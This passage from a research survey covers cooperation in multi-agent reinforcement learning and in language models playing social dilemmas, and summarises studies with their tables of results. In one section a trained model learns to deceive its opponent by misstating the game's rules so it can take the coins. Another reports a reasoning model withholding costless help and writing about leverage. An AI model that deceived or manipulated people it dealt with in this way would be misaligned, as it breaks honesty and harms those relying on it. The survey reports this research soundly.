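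In one payment scheme, an agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average reward minus the reported figure. This difference is added to the first agent's reward and subtracted from the neighbour's. If one player keeps exploiting another, the defector reports 5 and the victim's average is 0, so the difference is −5 and the defector ends up with 0 and the victim with 5. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the partner does, and remains so if all payoffs are scaled up or down together.

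The researchers tested the method in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Coins and a twelve-player harvesting game while rewards rose, decayed, jumped or fluctuated during training. It kept agents cooperating under all four patterns, apart from brief dips when fluctuating rewards came close to zero. Yang and colleagues' method remained effective in four-player Coins but became less effective in the other games. A method with a fixed payment of 1 point matched the new one under constant rewards but usually failed when rewards changed.

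The protocol's weak point is that it relies on honest reports. Suppose two agents are cooperating and earning 3 each. If one falsely reports an average of 0, its reply is −3, which raises its own reward to 6 and cuts its partner's to 0. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies can undermine cooperation, and their agents follow the protocol automatically.

The methods therefore make different demands:

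| | What makes the transfer happen | What an agent needs to know about the others |
|---|---|---|
| Charness and colleagues (people) | The experimenter's computer | Their payoffs and promises |
| Yang and colleagues | The simulation, without the recipient's consent | How they learn, and their parameters or an estimate of them |
| Christoffersen and colleagues | The simulation, after everyone agrees | Nothing about how they learn |
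| Altmann and colleagues | All agents following the protocol | Their truthfully reported rewards |

### Promises that nobody enforces

Critics can object that these methods assume away the problem, because they rely on an outside authority to make players keep their promises. The original dilemma has no such authority, and if it did, the authority could presumably make players cooperate in the first place. Christoffersen and colleagues state this assumption openly. In their method, a signed contract changes the agents' rewards directly, so "there is no concept of 'breaking' a contract".

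In a single game without enforcement, a partner who expects selfish behaviour will ignore the promise, because once the partner has cooperated, the promiser would lose h points by paying and gain nothing in return. Experiments with gifts, which agents can give at any time but cannot commit to in advance, fit this reasoning. Agents that could give gifts did little better than ordinary selfish learners in the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game.

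Repeating the game does not make the promise more effective either. A player who defects and then refuses to pay gains as much as one who promised nothing, so grim trigger needs the same discount factor as before.

The objection is correct about the original dilemma, but enforcing a payment can be much easier than enforcing cooperation. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* notes that contracts that prescribe actions are harder to specify and enforce than ones that only transfer rewards. The enforcer also only has to hold the money and see whether each player cooperated, without deciding what the players should do or how much they should pay. Charness and colleagues point to construction firms that post performance bonds and property buyers who deposit money with a neutral third party.

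Such arrangements have a cost, whereas enforcement in the experiments was free and error-free. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) models the evolution of players who agree in advance on compensation for breaking a deal. Cooperation reached substantial levels only when the cost of arranging the deal stayed within certain limits. People sometimes need no enforcer, as in Ostrom and colleagues' experiments.

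### Choosing whom to play with

A player who can leave a bad partner can punish them without an enforcer. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* credits Tullock with pointing out in 1985 that the option to leave can solve the dilemma, since players can abandon anyone who exploits them.

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave Q-learners this choice. In each round, every agent saw what all the others had done in their last game and picked one to play with. The chosen agent could not refuse. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the agents received no reward except from playing. When the researchers paired agents at random, they quickly learned to defect. When agents could choose, they went through four phases:

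- For about 2,500 episodes, they chose partners poorly and learned to defect.
- They then learned to pick partners who had just cooperated, and exploited them.
- From about episode 5,000, more agents began to defect against partners who had defected in their last game, and exploitation became less profitable.
- By about episode 15,000, most games ended in mutual cooperation.

The payoffs help explain the delay. An agent scores 1 point less by cooperating than by defecting, whatever its partner does, but an extra game with a cooperative partner gives a cooperator 3 points. Cooperating therefore raises an agent's total score if it attracts, on average, more than one such game for every three cooperative moves. In the second phase, cooperators attracted many extra games, but they scored 0 in most of them because their partners exploited them. Attracting partners became valuable only after agents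 had started to retaliate.

Most of the agents learned a strategy like tit-for-tat, except that each responded to its partner's last action even when that action was toward another agent. With too little exploration, the agents never reached the cooperative phase, and with too much they reached it sooner but cooperated less.

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis ran a comparable experiment with people in 2011. Participants in a network chose each round whether to pay to benefit all their neighbours. Cooperation declined when the network stayed fixed, when the researchers reshuffled it at random, and when people could change their connections only occasionally. It stayed high when people could change their connections often, because they tended to drop defectors and connect to cooperators.

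In both experiments, cooperation failed under random matching and lasted when players had enough choice of partner. The games differ too much to compare their cooperation rates. People also had an easier start, since many cooperate from the first round. Anastassacos and colleagues' agents first had to learn to recognise cooperators, and then to stop exploiting them.

Choice of partner matters more in the network game than in a two-player game. In the network game, as in a public goods game, a player who withholds cooperation hurts every neighbour, whereas dropping the connection to a defector affects only that defector.

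Partner choice needs reliable information about what others have done. Agents in the simulation saw a truthful record of each other's last move only, so an agent that had just punished a defector looked like a defector itself and attracted fewer partners. During the third phase, agents that always cooperated earned the most, because other agents punished the defectors and attracted fewer partners as a result. A longer record would let agents tell punishment from exploitation, but Anastassacos and colleagues kept it to one move so that the learned strategies would be easy to interpret.

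## Language models trained by reinforcement learning in social dilemmas

Most of the agents described so far started with random policies, so their first partners did not reciprocate. A language model is first trained on text that people wrote, then trained further to be a helpful assistant. It often cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma before anyone has trained it on the game, though in ways that only partly resemble how people cooperate. This early cooperation does not last, because ordinary reinforcement learning moves language models towards greedy play too.

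### Three mild dilemmas

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained open language models in three two-player games of ten rounds each:

- **Prisoner's dilemma**, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt calls the moves A and B and never names the game.
- **Split No-Comm**, in which the players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players see all the values. If their claims on an item add up to more than ten, they share it in proportion to their claims.
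- **Trust-and-Split**, in which they divide ten coins by the same rule. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players exchange one message each before making their claims, and both see the hands afterwards.

Cooperating in the two splitting games means leaving items to whoever values them more. The table gives the average points per round implied by the rules.

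| | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defecting against a cooperator | 5 | 141.7 | 52.5 |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 127.5 | 50 |
| Both defect | 1 | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperating with a defector | 0 | 68.3 | 25 |
| Basin of always-defect over ten rounds | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

All three games are prisoner's dilemmas, but they strongly favour cooperation. In Trust-and-Split, a player who cheats a cooperator gains an average of only 2.5 points, while mutual greed leaves each player 22.5 points worse off. The small basins in the last row mean that cooperating requires little trust. In Kasberger and colleagues' data, people cooperated in at least 80 percent of rounds in every treatment with a basin below 0.1, although they did not know which round would be the last.

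### Ordinary training makes the models greedy

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO, a policy-gradient method now common for language models. GRPO scores each game by comparing its reward with the rewards from other games that had the same starting conditions. Each model played against itself and learned only from its own reward.

In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's reward started above 1, the reward for mutual defection, and gradually fell to it. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy players before falling to the greedy level, while the Llama and Gemma models started out playing badly and went straight to greedy play. In Split No-Comm, the trained models claimed as much as they could of everything, including items that the other player valued more. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and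 then each claimed all the coins.

Language models that start out cooperating still face the incentive that leads small networks to defect. Their initial cooperation can even strengthen this incentive, because with these payoffs an agent gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector.

### Training with Advantage Alignment

The researchers then trained Qwen 2.5 7B with Advantage Alignment, which favours moves that help the partner when the agent has been doing well and harm the partner when the agent has been doing badly. They extended the method by having the model play an older version of itself in half of the games, and by comparing only games that shared the same random events, such as the same hands, so that luck would not be mistaken for skill.

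The researchers removed one part at a time to see which parts mattered, and ran each version three times. The table shows the average reward per round when the trained agents played each other.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without the alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| Without older versions as opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
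| Without grouping by random events | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |

Without the alignment term, the agents became greedy in every run, even though they still played against older versions of themselves. In Weis and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a varied pool of random strategies was enough for ordinary learners to cooperate. Older versions of one model are probably too similar to have the same effect.

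The full method made the model more cooperative than it was before training. Untrained Qwen earned about 27 points in Trust-and-Split, no more than greedy players do, and the method raised this to 41.

The trained agents also adapted to other kinds of partner, although not perfectly. In Split No-Comm, they earned 82.0 against players who always claimed everything, while those players earned 86.5. A player who always cooperated earned only 68.3 against the same opponents. The agents also took advantage of players who always cooperated, earning 134 to the cooperators' 103. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

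Two of the eight main runs in each splitting game ended with the rewards of greedy play, and one run in the prisoner's dilemma became unstable. The cause may be partly technical, since in the failed runs the probabilities used to update the model stopped matching those used during play, and the model's text drifted from the required format. When the researchers applied the same settings to a different model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs failed. The evidence that Advantage Alignment works for language models therefore comes from a single model family. Training also requires the partner's rewards, which competing firms would be unlikely to share, but the finished agent plays without them.

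### Exploiting a model that does not learn

A model that cooperates by habit is easy to exploit. Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model in Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, which they kept fixed and ran at low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to earn more than its opponent, and the gap kept widening. It sometimes gained this advantage by lying about the rules. When it held scissors and its opponent held rock, for example, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that the coins were therefore worth more to it. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims. In one exchange, its reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that the other player was deceiving it. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result.

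The researchers repeated the test against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent. The new learner could not exploit it and learned to cooperate. This matches Lerer and Peysakhovich's results with fixed teachers in Coins. GPT-OSS-120B might have resisted exploitation better at a higher reasoning setting.

### Untrained models compared with people

Social scientists increasingly use language models in place of human subjects, which has produced direct comparisons with human data. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve small open models in five kinds of game with published human results. The games were a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a bargaining game, a number-guessing game and a game in which a group has to agree on a shared name.

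| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods, first-round contribution | About 50% | 8 of 11 within 10 points |
| Public goods, last-round contribution | About 15% | None within 10 points |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 20–50% | Ten models at 73% or more, two at 7% or less |
| Share offered when splitting a sum | 40% | 1 of 12 within 5 points |

The models' averages matched people's mainly at the start. In the last round of the public goods game, seven of the eleven models contributed more than in the first, three contributed the same amount, and only one contributed less. A simple program that imitates conditional cooperators matched people better. Its contributions fell from 48 to 7 percent, much as people's do.

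The human range for the prisoner's dilemma is a weak standard because it combines many versions of the game. People cooperate in more than 80 percent of rounds when the payoffs and expected length are favourable enough, so a model that cooperates in 85 percent may still resemble people. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more informative comparison, in which keeping the same partner throughout raised people's cooperation but slightly lowered that of small open models.

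In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) compared whole distributions of choices instead of averages. Teo ran the public goods game with Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, under 360 combinations of settings, and compared the results with data from Herrmann and colleagues' participants in St. Gallen. The participants' contributions fell by 0.91 points per round, while the models' rose by an average of 0.13 to 0.24, depending on size.

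Further training as an assistant raised the models' first-round contributions more than any other setting, and model size had no clear effect. But no combination of settings reproduced the spread of human choices. Some people free ride, some match what others contribute and some contribute throughout, whereas copies of one model cluster around a single contribution level. Making a model's choices more random widens the cluster but doesn't create these different types.

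The largest model's answers resembled people's when Teo asked how much it would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. It raised its contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 points for every extra point from the others, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 typical of human conditional cooperators. But its contributions did not decline when it played the full game. One likely reason is that conditional cooperators contribute less in response to free riders, and a group of identical models contains few or none.

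### Punishment that backfires

In an experiment with people, the option to punish raised last-round contributions from about 3 points to 15. In Teo's simulations, it lowered contributions by up to 2.3 points. Models of some sizes punished high contributors more than low ones, although this also depended on the wording. Unlike people, the models showed almost no sign of revenge, and some singled out high contributors for punishment from the first round.

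Bin Tareaf found the same reversal with other models. Last-round contributions fell significantly in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by 53 percent of the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment and did not change in the two that never punished. Bin Tareaf did not measure which players were punished, so the reason for the falls is unclear. The models may have punished contributors, which also makes punishment less effective among people, or they may have responded badly to deserved punishment.

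### Contributions that ignore the risk

A group facing a shared danger should contribute more when the danger is greater. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested whether five commercial models do this. Six copies of a model each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. Each player keeps 20 units if all contribute 20, and an average of 40(1 − p) if nobody contributes, so reaching the target benefits the group only if p is above one half.

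The table shows the average contribution per player, out of 40. In the last column, the prompt used neutral wording and told each player that only its own cash payoff mattered.

| | No risk | 10% and 90% risk combined | No risk, selfish goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 |
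| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 |

Four of the models contributed when there was no risk, even though this benefited nobody. Except for Grok 4.20, whose contributions varied somewhat with risk, the models contributed about the same amount at every positive level of risk. People who played by these rules in an earlier experiment did respond to the risk, though not very successfully. Half of the groups met the target at 90 percent risk, and none did at 10 percent.

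Misunderstanding does not fully explain the models' behaviour. When the researchers asked separately which plan paid more on average, three models mostly answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but they still contributed the same amount regardless of the risk. When the selfish goal was stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved clearly from a low contribution at 10 percent risk (7.7) to a full share at 90 percent (20.1).

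Group success also did not reliably show how well a model played. Qwen3-235B contributed its share for nine rounds and then usually nothing in the tenth, so its groups reached the target in only 2 percent of games. Grok 4.20's groups always reached the target but kept contributing afterwards. When one copy of Qwen3-235B joined five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose own groups had never missed the target, the mixed group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games.

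### Does reasoning make models more selfish?

Developers train many newer models to reason at length before answering, and some evidence suggests that this makes them less cooperative. Teo cites two 2025 studies, by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in which reasoning models free rode more in public goods games. In Bin Tareaf's benchmark, telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step cut its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 99 percentage points. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 withheld help it could have given at no loss to itself and often wrote about "leverage", although that task was not a true social dilemma.

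Other results show little or no effect. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against programmed partners. Three reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) cooperated in 52 to 57 percent of rounds, compared with 43 to 57 percent for three older models without reasoning training. The two groups also differed in size and other training, and in the main runs the researchers asked only the newer models to explain every choice.

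The cleanest test of whether reasoning affects cooperation compares the same model with its reasoning turned on and off. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) included two such pairs among 25 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5 percent of choices without reasoning and 26.5 percent with it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in between 39 and 40 percent in both conditions. Two pairs of small models are too few to settle the question, but they are evidence against a large general effect.

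Reasoning may instead make models follow the incentives more closely, which would explain much of the disagreement. Selfish players should free ride in a public goods game with a known end. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they do best by cooperating with a generous partner until near the end, and de Melo and colleagues' reasoning models cooperated with such partners 91 percent of the time. When the researchers changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always best, the reasoning models always cooperated, while the older models did so about 60 percent of the time.

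In the last round against a generous partner, GPT-5.2 always defected, as a selfish player should, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated, so incentives do not fully explain the models' choices.

A model's developer seems to affect cooperation more than reasoning does. Cooperation rates among the models Affonso tested ranged from 1.5 percent (GPT-5 nano) to 71.5 percent (Claude Opus 4.6). OpenAI's small models became less cooperative over successive generations, while Google's Flash models became more so. These rates are not fully comparable, because nine frontier models faced only programmed opponents and the others also played each other. But the models also differed in how they responded to cooperation. After a partner cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time, while GPT-5 nano did so 2 percent of the time.

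Late-2026 models still differ, as the Clean Up experiment described earlier showed for GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

### Large groups

People may soon have assistants that compete for shared resources on their behalf. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups of up to 256 such agents. They had three models write strategies for either a selfish or a public-spirited user, then turn each strategy into a program. The programs played a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a harvesting game.

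The researchers also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. The table shows how many users were still public-spirited at the end. Welfare is scaled from 0 (the worst possible total) to 100 (the best).

| | Public-spirited users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Public-spirited users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65 | 11% | 4 |
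| Collective risk | 18% | 57 | 9% | 23 |
| Harvesting | 56% | 91 | 19% | 15 |

Small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn a lot and attract imitators. In a group of 64, this almost never happens by chance.

Part of the difference in the public goods game comes from the payoffs. The pot always doubles before the players share it, so each contributed point returns 0.5 points to the contributor in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. The contributor's net loss on each point is therefore almost twice as large in the larger group.

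Language models have much less trouble when the agents' interests don't conflict. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) asked two models to write a single program for all ten agents in Gathering or Clean Up and to improve it using the average reward. In Clean Up, the best programs adjusted the number of cleaners to the amount of pollution and earned 2.75 points per step as a group, while a Q-learner scored slightly below zero. These models could plan how to divide the work, which was difficult for many learning agents. The experiment did not test whether each agent would keep to the plan if it could gain by leaving the cleaning to others.

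### What can distort these tests

The games in these experiments appear in many textbooks and papers, so a model may repeat a familiar answer instead of working one out. Bin Tareaf tested this by changing the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating was best in every round. Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 percent of last rounds, even though defecting only lost points. It seems to have reproduced the usual last-round defection when the reason for it was absent. Piche and colleagues hid the game's name, but a model could still recognise the payoffs, which are just as familiar. Recall cannot explain why their models' behaviour drifted during training, however, because the game stayed the same.

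Small changes to the prompt can affect cooperation as much as the incentives do. In Bin Tareaf's test, listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time when shown one past round and 25 percent when shown 80. In the same experiment, Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated, at every history length. Yet Affonso found that this model cooperated only 14 percent of the time after its partner had cooperated. A model's cooperation rate therefore means little without the exact prompt and opponents.

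Most of these games also have a fixed number of rounds, so a selfish player should defect at least in the last one. Affonso notes that 10 to 20 percent of people still cooperate in that round. In his experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round 57 percent of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro never did. Teo's largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 points more when the game had no fixed end, as theory predicts, but it generally did not contribute less when told in the prompt that the round was the last.

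The same issue affects how to interpret Piche and colleagues' results. Two agents that cooperated for nine rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and defected in the tenth would average 2.8 points. The trained agents averaged 2.96, so they usually cooperated to the end. Advantage Alignment can produce this because it favours helping the partner after past gains, even in the last round. A purely selfish opponent could still gain 2 points by defecting in the tenth round, so steady cooperation is the best reply to these agents only if the opponent cannot tell which round is the last.
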